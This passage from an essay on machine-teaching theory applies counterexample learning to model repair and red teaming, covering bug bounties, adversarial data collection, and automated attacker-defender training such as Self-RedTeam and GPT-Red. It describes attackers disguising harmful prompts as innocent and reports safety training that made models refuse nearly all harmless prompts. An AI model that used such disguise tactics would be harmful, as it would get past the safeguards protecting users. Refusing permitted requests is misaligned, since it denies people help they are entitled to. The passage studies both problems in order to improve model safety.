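Software engineers use the same cycle to write programs automatically. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a synthesiser produces a candidate program, and a verifier either confirms that it meets the specification or returns an input on which it fails. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, note that this cycle always ends with the correct program if there are finitely many candidates, but may not if there are infinitely many. The simplest failing input is useful to people debugging by hand, and Jha and Seshia asked whether such minimal counterexamples would let a synthesiser find programs it otherwise couldn't.

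In their example, the target program accepts the points of a small square with opposite corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The synthesiser starts with a program that accepts every point with whole-number coordinates, and the verifier returns the wrongly accepted point nearest the centre. The first four counterexamples might be (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which together determine all four sides. A verifier that returned (1000, 0) would leave the sides almost entirely undetermined.

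Even so, Jha and Seshia prove that minimal counterexamples don't extend what a synthesiser can find. In their model, each program accepts some set of whole numbers. The synthesiser receives a stream of numbers that the target accepts, and its counterexamples are numbers that the candidate accepts and the target rejects. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right program. A synthesiser with an ordinary verifier can find the smallest counterexample by restricting its candidate to the number 0 and submitting the result, then doing the same with 1, 2 and so on until the verifier returns a counterexample.

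The theorem is about which programs a synthesiser can eventually find, so minimal counterexamples may still save time. If the smallest counterexample is a million, the search takes 1,000,001 extra checks. The synthesiser must also be free to submit these cut-down programs even if they aren't on its list of candidates, a freedom similar to that of an improper learner.

Jha and Seshia then considered a verifier that returns a counterexample only if it is smaller than some correct example the synthesiser has already seen. With this verifier, the synthesiser can't learn cut-offs, where the target accepts all numbers below some limit, because every counterexample is larger than every correct example and so the verifier never returns one. With ordinary counterexamples, the synthesiser can raise its limit by one until it gets a counterexample, then lower it by one. But Jha and Seshia also construct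 a class that a synthesiser can learn only with the restricted verifier. Counterexamples close to known correct examples may help a person find a fault, but they aren't always enough to determine the rule.

Jha and Seshia's *A theory of formal synthesis via inductive learning* (2017) relates the speed of convergence to the teaching dimension when the set of candidate programs is finite. Kumar and colleagues' equality makes this relation precise for a synthesiser that may propose any program that fits the counterexamples so far. The teaching dimension is then the smallest number of counterexamples with which the best verifier can guarantee success. For a box on a 20 by 20 grid, that number is six. A verifier that returns arbitrary failures may need many more, and a synthesiser with a well-chosen ranking may need fewer.

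### Language models that learn from counterexamples

The theorems assume a learner that can keep track of every remaining rule. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, which can't do this. The model had to infer a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, from strings labelled as matching or not. Software compared each proposed pattern with the target and returned strings that only one of them matched. These counterexamples accumulated in the model's prompt, while its weights stayed the same.

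Liu, Sala and colleagues compared three set-ups. One gave the model growing numbers of random labelled strings and no counterexamples. Another gave it counterexamples. The full version also had the model reflect on why its last pattern failed, and had software send back any pattern that was invalid or didn't fit the examples. The patterns came from a simple language with three letters and an extended one closer to everyday use. Difficulty depended on how deeply a pattern nested one repetition inside another. The table gives the share of runs that found the target:

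| Patterns | Random examples | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Simple, depth 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, depth 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, depth 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

At depth 4, these figures correspond to 2 successes in 63 runs with random examples and 24 with the full version. The model was OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. With the full version, the stronger GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 85.7% at the same difficulty, so the learner, not the feedback, accounted for much of the remaining failure.

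This comparison of random examples with counterexamples doesn't show how much the choice among counterexamples matters. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this in a further experiment, where they grouped similar counterexamples so that a single report could stand for, say, all ten strings that consist of an S, a digit and a fixed ending. With the full version, grouped reports raised success from 47.6% to 85.7% on simple patterns of depth 2, and from 52.4% to 76.2% at depth 3. Each figure rests on 21 runs, so one run changes it by almost five percentage points, but the gains are large enough to suggest that a report covering a whole group of failures helps considerably more than a single case.

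Counterexamples without reflection or repair usually used fewer tokens and were more successful than random examples. Adding reflection and repair raised success further but used more tokens.

The software could return exact counterexamples because a program can check whether two regular expressions match the same strings. Developers have no such check for a language model's behaviour, so they have to rely on whatever failures people find.

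The experiment also tested whether a language model is a consistent learner. Liu and colleagues found that the model sometimes proposed patterns that contradicted examples in its own prompt, so they added the repair step. Without it, success on simple patterns fell from 85.7% to 66.7% at depth 2 and from 76.2% to 66.7% at depth 3. Leaving out reflection lowered success to 76.2% at depth 2 and did not change it at depth 3.

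## What a teacher must know and how people teach in practice

Counts of the examples a teacher needs assume a consistent learner, and a language model that contradicts examples in its own prompt isn't one. The counts also assume that the teacher knows the target rule, knows which rules the learner considers possible, and can find a small set of examples that eliminates every rule but the target. A developer repairing a language model can't fully rely on any of these assumptions.

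### Wrong labels and forgotten examples

Suppose the teacher in filter (a) wants to teach a cut-off of 401 but mistakenly labels level 401 "allow". This label and the correct label "allow" for level 400 fit every cut-off from 402 upwards, so the learner adopts a wrong rule and sees no contradiction.

The same is true of any smallest teaching set. If the teacher leaves out one of its examples, some wrong rule fits the rest, and that rule must give the missing instance the opposite label. So if the teacher mislabels that instance, the whole set fits the wrong rule. The redundant examples in a long random log may expose the error.

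A developer who is unsure of the target can't use the most informative examples. If the developer knows only that level 380 is fine and level 421 is not, the learner is left with 41 possible cut-offs, and the developer can't label the examples that would separate them. These methods also work for any target rule, so someone could use them to deliberately teach a wrong one.

A learner who forgets even a few examples from a small teaching set may be unable to identify the concept. Suppose a learner has a 90% chance of remembering an example each time it is shown, independently of other showings. The learner remembers both examples for a single cut-off 81% of the time, but remembers all 100 examples for 50 separate cut-offs only about once in 38,000 attempts. If the teacher shows each example three times, or 300 showings in total, the learner remembers all 100 about 90% of the time.

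### When every rule is possible

Suppose there are n types of request and the developer might want to block any combination of them, so the class contains 2^n rules. Each rule has n rivals that differ from it on just one type. Only an example of that type can eliminate the rival, so the teacher has to show all n types. This holds for every rule, so recursive teaching has no easier rules to remove first, and the RTD is also n. An adversary can force n mistakes by contradicting the learner's prediction for each type in turn, and the halving argument shows that it can't force more.

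With 1,000 types, the teaching dimension, the RTD and the mistake bound are therefore all 1,000. A teacher who knows the target needs as many examples as someone who reads out the correct labels in alphabetical order. No-clash teaching can halve this number by pairing the types, but only if the teacher and the learner have agreed on a table beforehand.

A large neural network can fit almost any labelling of its training examples. If its class contained every rule it can represent, with no preference among them, a teacher would be in this position. Networks do generalise from their training examples to similar cases, so training must favour some rules over others. These preferences depend on the architecture, the earlier training data, the starting weights and the method of adjusting them, and nobody has written down the class that results.

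Suppose that any combination of the 1,000 types is possible, but the learner always chooses the rule that blocks as few types as it can. To teach it to block three particular types, the teacher shows those three. A learner that prefers to block as many types as it can learns nothing from the same three examples, so the teacher has to show it the other 997. A teacher who doesn't know which kind of learner they have must show all 1,000. Even a teacher who knows the learner's preference needs all 1,000 for some target, because the RTD is 1,000 whatever the learner prefers.

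The learner may also need to know something about the class that no example can convey. Goldman and Kearns consider a filter that blocks a request if it has all the features on at least one of k lists. If k is 3 and the lists contain 20 features in total, the learner needs at most 23 examples, provided it knows that there are three lists. Examples can force the learner to add a list, but they can't stop it from adding another. A developer teaching a model that a policy has exactly three exceptions has a similar problem.

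### Finding a small teaching set

Even a teacher who has the full table of rules may be unable to find the smallest teaching set. Goldman and Kearns prove that this task is equivalent to set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every object on a list. Here the objects are the target's rivals, and each instance corresponds to the set of rivals that label it differently from the target.

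Set cover is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Shinohara and Miyano independently reached the same conclusion about teaching. The problem remains hard even if each instance is a positive example for at most three rules.

A greedy teacher repeatedly shows the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals. This gives the smallest possible set for a cut-off of 401 in filter (a), but not for every target. Suppose a target has six rivals. One example eliminates rivals 1, 2 and 3, a second eliminates 4, 5 and 6, and a third eliminates 2, 3, 5 and 6. The greedy teacher starts with the third and then needs the other two to eliminate rivals 1 and 4, so it uses three examples when the first two would be enough.

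Václav Chvátal proved that the greedy method stays within a logarithmic factor of the minimum number of examples, which is at most about 7.5 times the minimum when there are 1,000 rivals. But the method has to go through the rivals, and there may be far too many. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible lists of conditions. Goldman and Kearns's recipe for such lists avoids going through the rivals. They also asked how hard set cover is in general when the sets have such short descriptions.

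In some classes, a teacher does not have to search for the best examples. Goldman and Kearns call a class closed under exclusive-or if, for any two rules in it, the class also contains the rule that blocks exactly the requests on which they disagree. In such a class, any example that eliminates a rival eliminates at least half of the remaining rivals. A teacher can therefore teach any of 1,024 rules with at most 10 examples, as long as each one eliminates a rival.

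Recursive teaching takes still more computation, because the teacher and the learner must both find the easiest rules in every round. Juba and Williams (2013), in *Massive Online Teaching to Bounded Learners*, call it troublesome to assume that a learner knows the sizes of the smallest teaching sets, since computing them is NP-hard.

### Learners whose class the teacher doesn't know

In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) note that a teacher may know that the learner is a neural network without knowing its size or settings. They add that even if the teacher knew those details, it is unclear how the teacher would use them to choose examples. They ask what happens when the learner uses one of several hypothesis classes and the teacher doesn't know which.

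In one construction, each request has a score on each of k scales, and the learner applies a cut-off to just one scale. Every request has either all positive or all negative scores, and the target blocks the positive ones, so a cut-off at 0 is correct on any scale. The first of the k positive requests has its lowest score, 1, on the first scale, the second has it on the second scale, and so on. The k negative requests have the same scores with the signs reversed.

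A teacher who knows that the learner uses the first scale needs to show only request 1 and its mirror image, the two closest to the boundary. If the teacher leaves out request 2, a learner that uses the second scale can put its cut-off at 1.5 and get request 2 wrong. A teacher who doesn't know the scale therefore has to show all 2k requests. With 50 scores, that means 100 examples instead of two.

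The teacher may also agree with the learner about the features but not know which cases the learner is unsure about. Suppose 1,000 types fall into ten groups of 100, and the learner considers only "block nothing" and the 100 rules that each block a single type from one particular group. Teaching "block nothing" takes 100 examples if the teacher knows which group it is and 1,000 if not.

Juba and Williams show that very simple learners aren't necessarily easier to teach. They consider a version of filter (b) with a type for every string of n bits. For each type z, there is a very simple learner that starts by blocking only z and stops blocking it when it sees that z is allowed. Each of these learners makes one mistake, but a teacher who wants to reach them all with a single sequence of examples has to show all 2^n types, which is 1,048,576 examples for 20 bits.

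Juba and Williams's positive result limits mistakes instead. If a consistent learner has s bits of memory and inputs are n bits long, random examples teach it any rule it can learn, and with high probability it makes at most on the order of n × s mistakes. A teacher who knows the learner can teach the rule with a tailored sequence of about n × s examples. They conclude that "there are no slow learners, only bad teachers". But the bound is useless for a large network. Ten billion weights of 16 bits each make s 160 billion, so even with 1,000-bit inputs, n × s is 1.6 × 10^14.

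### Testing the learner

A teacher can do much better if it can test the learner. In Dasgupta and colleagues' interactive version, the learner gives the teacher its current rule after each batch of examples. The teacher can't read the rule but can try it on any instance. The teacher only needs to know an upper limit on the size of the class.

The teacher starts by giving every instance the same small weight and a random threshold. Whenever the learner proposes a rule, the teacher keeps doubling the weights of all the instances that the rule gets wrong until those weights add up to at least 1. It then shows the learner any instance whose weight has passed its threshold. Instances that the learner repeatedly gets wrong are the most likely to become examples. The method adapts an existing algorithm for set cover in which the objects arrive one at a time.

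If the smallest teaching set has t examples, this teacher needs on the order of t × log |X| × log |C|, where X is the set of instances and C the class. For a cut-off on 1,000 levels with a 5% chance of failure allowed, Dasgupta and colleagues' formula gives at most 227 examples on average, and for a million levels it gives about 720. Both figures are much higher than the two examples in the smallest teaching set, but a teacher who can't test the learner might have to label every level.

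This teacher reduces the number of examples but not the number of checks. It finds the learner's errors by comparing the rule with the target on every instance in every round. For 1,000 levels, that can mean about 22 rounds of 1,000 checks. Dasgupta and colleagues show that a teacher who doesn't know the class must test every instance. For endless sets of instances, such as prompts, they suggest drawing a random sample and treating it as the whole set, which leaves some error on instances outside the sample.

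Neural networks raise a further difficulty, because they don't jump from one rule that fits to another. Training changes the weights a little after each example or batch, by an amount that depends on the error. Suppose a learner has a single weight w and predicts wx for an input x, while the correct answer is 5x. After each example, it changes w by the step size times x times its error. Each example then multiplies the distance between w and 5 by

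1 − (step size) × x².

With a step size of 0.01 and x = 1, each example reduces the learner's distance from 5 by 1%, so it takes about 690 examples to make that distance a thousand times smaller. With x = 10, the reduction is 100%, so one example takes the learner exactly to 5.

The teacher has to know the step size to do this. If the step size is really 0.03, the example with x = 10 multiplies the distance by −2, so a learner that starts at 0 ends up at 15. A teacher who then asks for the learner's prediction at x = 1 gets 15 instead of 5 and can work out the true step size. A second example, with x of about 5.8, then takes the learner to 5.

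*Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu et al., 2018) studies a teacher who can't fully see the learner's model and estimates its state by giving it exams. The paper proves that such a teacher can still make the learner converge faster than passive learning does. Dasgupta and colleagues describe the learner as a linear model, and the teacher as knowing the learner's algorithm but representing the data differently from the learner. The developer of a language model also knows the training algorithm, but the model is very far from linear.

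### When watching the learner helps

A teacher who knows a gradient learner's starting point and exact update rule can calculate every later state, so observing the learner doesn't help. Observation also doesn't help with a learner that may choose any rule consistent with the examples, and *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* proves the same for a learner that ranks all the rules in a fixed order.

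Watching the learner can help if the learner prefers rules close to its current one and several are equally close. In one of the paper's examples, a rule consists of one or two rectangles on a grid, and the learner has two when the target has only one. When the teacher shows that a cell in the extra rectangle is wrong, the learner makes the smallest change that excludes the cell. There are often several such changes, and a teacher who can't see which one the learner made may have to show every cell in the learner's initial rectangles. A teacher who can see the change can choose the next examples from the cells that remain. The advantage of watching therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of cells in the learner's initial rule.

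People behave somewhat like this learner. In an experiment with 215 online participants, some drew two rectangles and then saw a changed grid that a single rectangle would also fit. They kept two rectangles 89% of the time. The interface let them drag the edges of their old rectangles, which may have encouraged small changes.

Another experiment compared teaching methods on 200 people using an 8 by 8 grid. The adaptive teacher needed the fewest examples and the random teacher needed the most. A greedy set-cover teacher did nearly as well as the adaptive one when the target had two rectangles, but much worse when people had to go from two rectangles to one. Adjusting a language model after each report may likewise only slightly narrow the range of requests it needlessly refuses, so a developer would do well to test which ones it still refuses before choosing the next example.

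### How people choose examples

In these theories, the teacher calculates which examples to show, but people who are trying to be helpful choose quite differently. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant placed photographs of 31 objects along a ruler, from hardest to easiest to grasp, and labelled each one. They then held up cards for the robot and told it the labels, using as few cards as they thought necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze but, unknown to the participants, learned nothing.

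The participants were teaching a cut-off on a scale of graspability, so two cards, one on each side of the boundary, would have been enough. They used about eight on average and up to 15. Twenty started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and none in or near the ambiguous region. Khan and colleagues sorted the participants into three strategies. Fourteen worked inwards from the two extremes, 14 moved along the scale in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects. All three were among the 16 participants who could explain themselves in ordinary language, while the other 15 could only say "graspable" or "not graspable". Most participants said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples.

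Khan and colleagues argue that this can be sensible, because a learner may not know which feature of an object matters. A cup and a chair near the boundary may also differ in colour, weight and price. They model a learner that picks a cut-off on any single feature, at random, from those that fit the examples. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true cut-off is at ½ on the one that matters. After one positive example at a and one negative example at b, the learner's expected error is

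((½ − b)² + (a − ½)²  + c) / (2(a − b + c)),

where c is the total difference between the two objects on the irrelevant features. If there are no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the teacher should choose a and b as close to ½ as possible. With ten irrelevant features, c is about 3.3 on average, because two random values differ by a third on average. The best choices are then about 0.94 and 0.06. The expected error is about 44%, compared with 50% for a pair at the boundary, so the clear pair helps only a little, but the boundary pair is no better than tossing a coin. Once the learner knows which feature matters, examples near the boundary become the useful ones.

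In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) had people teach a virtual agent concepts defined by lists of conditions. Each object had a top and a bottom piece, each with a shape, a colour and a size, making six features. A "house", for example, was any object with a pink triangle on top and a square at the bottom. Goldman and Kearns's method teaches "house" in five examples and any such concept in at most seven. A learner that asks its own questions needs between 10 and 64 questions in the worst case. A learner that sees random examples needs 96 for a 95% chance of an error rate of at most 10%.

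Each condition had ten participants. Without instructions, people taught much better than random selection, but not optimally. When Cakmak and Thomaz explained the optimal method in everyday words, people improved but still did not teach optimally. They could easily show two positive examples that differed on every irrelevant feature. They were worse at the next step, changing each relevant feature in turn to show that it mattered. Most lost track of which features they had already varied.

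Cakmak and Thomaz then gave that step to the learner. The person showed the two positive examples and pressed a button marked "Any questions?", and the learner asked about one feature at a time. Every participant in this group taught the concept completely, with an optimal or nearly optimal number of examples. The person knows which features are irrelevant and can change them all at once, which the learner can't safely do. But the learner keeps better track of what it has already asked.

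*Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021) studies a learner that asks its own questions and a teacher who adds one example to each answer. An ideal teacher who can choose any example keeps the total number of examples to at most twice the teaching dimension. A greedy teacher limited to examples related to the learner's question can leave the learner worse off than it would be alone. Wang and colleagues also cite Steve Hanneke's result that a learner without a teacher, if it chooses its questions as well as possible, needs at most about log |C| times as many labels as it would with the best teacher.

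People may also become better teachers if they can see how the learner responds. Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, recruited 800 people online to teach a program the borders between three coloured regions on a map. After a warm-up, each participant did this for 12 maps. They could click on eight points per map, and after each click they saw the program's current borders and its score.

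Half of the participants taught a nearest-neighbour learner, which gives each point the colour of the closest example, and the other half taught a decision tree, which applies a chain of if-then rules. Nobody told them how either program worked. They did better than random clicks with both, but improved more clearly with practice when teaching the nearest-neighbour learner. When the map also showed their earlier clicks, they beat random selection from the second map onwards, compared with the seventh when it didn't. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that the clicked points correspond directly to the nearest-neighbour model but less directly to a decision tree's rules. If so, people who report failures in a language model will probably find it hard to learn which reports help most, because they can't see how an example changes the model and often have to wait for the next release to see any effect.

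### Language models as teachers

Developers might also use a language model to choose the examples. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) tested several models on a task that researchers had earlier given to people. The teacher sees a network of one-way links with rewards along the way, and the route that a learner took through it. The teacher may reveal one link to help the learner choose a better route next time. To choose that link well, the teacher has to infer from the poor route which links the learner doesn't know about. A simpler teacher might reveal a link with a large reward, even if the learner already knows about it.

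Most of the language models did well, and they found similar networks easy or hard as people did. Among several models of teaching, one in which the teacher infers what the learner doesn't know and then picks the best link gave the best fit to most of the language models' choices. This is encouraging, but the teacher in this task can see the whole network and tell which route is better. It doesn't have to work out which rules a neural network treats as possible.

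The researchers also tried prompts that directed the models' attention either to what the learner knew or to the rewards. The models followed the prompts, but they didn't reliably teach better afterwards on networks where the simple rules of thumb give the wrong answer, and some taught worse. Instructions helped the people in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment more, but those instructions gave a complete method for choosing the examples.

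## How red teams choose what to report

Like a cooperative teacher, a red team that works for a developer wants the model to improve, but it seldom chooses examples for what they would teach. It looks for failures that are clear, severe or new. It also usually knows less than a teacher about the target and the learner, has to search for every example, and writes up its findings for people to read.

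### The brief and the pay

OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods to an early version of a model to make a claim about one of its capabilities or assess it. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the purpose is to provide additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects outside assessors to help confirm that a developer's internal tests are effective. In Angluin's terms, these teams are asked to answer an equivalence query and, if the answer is no, to give some counterexamples as evidence, but they aren't asked which counterexample would help the developer most.

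Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid failure they report, commonly pay more for severe failures and nothing for repeats. With filter (a), this can work against repair, because the highest bounties go to the reports that help least in finding the correct cut-off. If the cut-off should be 401 and the model blocks nothing, the most severe failure is level 1,000, and reporting it eliminates only one rule. A developer who fixes only what each report covers could pay 600 bounties before the model is right. Severe failures should still be fixed first, because they do the most harm.

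### Paying people to fool a model

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment on paying workers for each model failure. Workers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers. One group worked without a model. Two other groups saw the answers of a live model, either BERT or ELECTRA, and tried to make it fail. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and those facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, so fooling it on all five doubled their pay. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same 10,000 passages. In the BERT group, about 13,600 questions, or roughly one in four, fooled the model and went into the final data.

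The researchers then trained models on three sets of about 11,300 questions. One set held only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample from the same workers, including questions that BERT had answered correctly. The last came from the group that worked without a model. The table gives the share of test questions that RoBERTa, a model nobody in the study had tried to fool, answered exactly right after each kind of training:

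| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample from the same workers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier set that people wrote to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP, also adversarial | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial questions but usually hurt it on other kinds. When the researchers trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside test sets, by more than ten percentage points on six of them. The gap narrowed when they added the new questions to 23,100 existing examples, a setup closer to how a developer uses red-team reports.

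Training on the random sample usually worked better than training on the successes alone. In Littlestone's theory, a learner can ignore every case it got right without weakening its mistake bound, but these networks did better when their training data included some of those cases. A developer who trains only on the failures a red team found may therefore get worse results than one who also keeps the attempts that didn't work.

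Payment also changed what people wrote about. Of the 1,130 ordinary questions in the validation set, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". In the matching set of questions that had fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so workers moved to other subjects. Some wrote puzzles about the wording of the passage, although the instructions forbade it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit until the model fails. This format would be useful to a teacher, because comparing the original with the edited version shows which change mattered.

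### Twenty rounds against an improving model

Kaushik and colleagues' workers faced a model that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected three datasets in parallel over 20 rounds, adding 550 sentences to each per round. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't. For the first dataset, workers saw no model. For the second, they faced the same model throughout, and for the third, they faced a model retrained after each round on everything collected so far. Workers earned a bonus whenever a sentence fooled the model and other workers confirmed its label. For the final test, researchers wrote about 1,000 sentences without looking at any model's answers.

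Ordinary data gave the best results over the first four rounds. By the twentieth, the model trained on sentences written against an improving model was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was right about 79% of the time. Training on sentences written against a fixed model gave a result between these two. People scored 93.2%.

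This crossover fits the pattern of random draws in filter (a). Ordinary examples help most early on, and deliberately chosen examples become valuable once only the hard cases remain. A language model that is ready for release is probably in that later phase, so the experiment gives some support for training it on red-team findings.

The advantage had limits. An adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, although Wallace and colleagues judged that a small number of them was still better value. When they trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same data, it scored 83.1% with ordinary sentences and 85.8% with those written against the improving model, which is about 16% fewer errors. Examples that target one model's weaknesses help its successor somewhat less. On two test sets unrelated to the ten paragraphs, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy.

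Both studies used small models and questions with agreed answers. They found that adversarial data helps with cases like those the adversaries explored, but neither found that it reliably helps with other cases.

### What a tester knows and what a search costs

Wallace and colleagues also found that people disagreed more often about how to label difficult, informative examples. At least three other workers labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped it if too many disagreed. They kept 7,684 of the 11,000 ordinary sentences (70%) and 6,911 of the 11,000 written against the improving model (63%).

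A red team can be confident that a clearly dangerous answer is a failure, but often only the developer can say whether a borderline answer violates its policy, and the developer may not have decided. Reporting clear violations avoids arguing over such cases. Khan and colleagues' participants also preferred clear examples when they taught a robot, but a developer's model may need borderline ones.

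Testers can find out much more about the learner. The attacker in *GPT-Red* may send a limited number of trial attacks to the model being tested. It often sees the full response and the probabilities behind it, and can revise its attack before submitting a final version. OpenAI found that attackers succeeded more often when they refined one attempt over a series of queries than when they made the same number of independent attempts.

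This access shows where the current model fails, but a teacher needs to know which rule the learner will adopt after training on the example. Two failures may look equally bad in testing, yet training on one may fix many related errors while training on the other fixes only that failure. A tester can find out which failure is more useful only by training a copy of the model on each and testing it again, which a developer can do but an outside red team normally can't.

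Teaching theory also leaves out the work of finding examples. A tester who succeeds with probability p on each attempt needs 1/p attempts per failure on average, and each successful repair lowers p. If p starts at one in four, roughly the rate for Kaushik and colleagues' BERT group, and each repair halves it, ten reports take about 4,092 attempts, including 2,048 for the tenth, though they count as only ten examples in the theory. Wallace and colleagues saw the same trend on a small scale. Workers fooled the improving model less and less often, while their success rate against the fixed model stayed roughly constant. For GPT-Red, OpenAI used about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model.

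The effort of searching also affects which failures reach the developer. An undirected search finds each type of failure in proportion to how many inputs trigger it, so the developer sees common failures first and repeatedly, and may never see rare ones. Making a failure more informative takes extra work after the tester has found it. Suppose a tester discovers that the model in filter (a) wrongly allows level 700. The tester could locate the cut-off at 401 with up to ten further judgements about what the policy requires, and then report levels 400 and 401. Those judgements might save the developer several releases, but a tester paid per failure has little reason to make them.

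### Why harmful requests alone are not enough

Red teams that look for harmful answers mostly report requests the model should have refused. If they report only these, every example has the same label, and a rule that blocks everything fits them all. For example, if a red team reports every level from 401 to 1,000 in filter (a), every cut-off from 1 to 401 still fits the 600 reports, including the one that blocks every request. Adding one example showing that level 400 is allowed leaves only the target, 401.

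The same happens with the box filter on the 20 by 20 grid, where the target blocks first scores from 5 to 12 and second scores from 8 to 15. The target contains 64 kinds of request. Even if a red team reported all 64, every box that contains the target would still fit, and there are 5 × 9 × 8 × 6 = 2,160 of these. Adding the four allowed requests just outside the target's corners eliminates every box except the target. These requests are near misses, harmless cases that differ only slightly from harmful ones. Complaints about needless refusals leave the opposite gap, because a filter that blocks nothing fits all of them.

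A learner that blocks as little as possible could learn what to block from harmful requests alone, as recursive teaching shows, but a developer can't count on a neural network to have that preference. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared several safety training methods. One of them, LLM-LAT, nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut the share of harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered in one benchmark from 92.4% to 0.4%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

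Examples of ordinary harmless requests solve only part of the problem. In filter (a), adding the example that level 50 is allowed rules out blocking everything, but 351 cut-offs still fit the examples, and most of them would block many legitimate requests. A developer who mixes red-team reports with everyday conversations may likewise end up with a model that chats normally and refuses anything resembling a report.

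Liu and colleagues build near misses into their method Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Half of its 26,000 starting prompts are harmless. The attacker rewrites the harmful prompts to look innocent and the harmless ones to look suspicious. It scores if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless prompt, so it has a reason to search for both kinds of failure.

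They prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof counts a response as safe if its reward is at least zero, and it assumes that a plain refusal earns exactly zero. A model that refused everything would therefore also count as safe, so only the additional rewards for answering harmless prompts push the defender towards being useful.

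*GPT-Red* treats refusals differently depending on the kind of attack. Most of the training concerns prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source is meant to divert a model from its task. The defender must both resist the attack and finish the original task, so refusing earns no reward. For attempts to obtain prohibited information, the score measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, so a refusal would do well on that measure alone. The model's other training tasks therefore have to discourage excessive refusal, which OpenAI's evaluations also test for.

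### Training the attacker and the model together

In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together, sharing each finding and testing each fix as they go. Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red automate something similar by training an attacker and a defender at the same time, so each repair changes what the attacker looks for next.

Liu and colleagues compared this with the more usual approach of training a model on a fixed collection of attacks. The results for Qwen 2.5 14B, on prompts written to disguise their purpose, were:

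| Training | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Harmful answers on WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 12.2% | 98.8% |
| An attacker that trains alongside | 37.2% | 8.0% | 96.9% |

The model trained jointly with its attacker was safer but refused needlessly slightly more often. Joint training took 44% to 48% longer without an additional fine-tuning stage to preserve conversational quality, mainly because it generated 50% more training samples. With that stage, the total times were almost equal.

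Joint training also made the attacks more varied. An attacker that trained against an unchanging defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% when the defender trained too. OpenAI saw a similar narrowing when it trained an attacker against a single defender, and responded by adding many defenders with different strengths. In teaching terms, an attacker that repeats one successful tactic keeps supplying examples that eliminate the same rules. A human red team that reuses its favourite techniques would have the same weakness.

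*GPT-Red* compares three attackers that supplied training data to a smaller model: a fixed language model, the same model with permission to test its attacks first, and an attacker that trained throughout. The third attacker gave the fastest improvement and the best final robustness on attacks from outside the training set. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, along with tasks and whole domains left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every category, and 89% in its best category. In an exercise modelled on a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time.

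The low success rate is encouraging, but the developer measured it in its own tests, using the same attacker whose attacks the model had trained on. The tests on held-out tasks are stronger evidence that the repairs generalise. GPT-Red found more working attacks than the competition's human participants had, but OpenAI notes that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

In Self-RedTeam, a separate classifier decides which prompts and responses are harmful, so the defender learns the classifier's version of the target, including any mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested for this by training with a different classifier, and 8 of 11 safety measures improved. They also found gains on tests that used other judges. Their results are therefore unlikely to come from overfitting to one judge, but a policy that no classifier represents well would still be hard to teach this way.

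An attacker of this kind earns its reward for the current failure, whether the resulting repair covers one input or a million. It therefore has no reason to prefer either informative or uninformative counterexamples, and unlike the adversary in Littlestone's game, it doesn't save any for later.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

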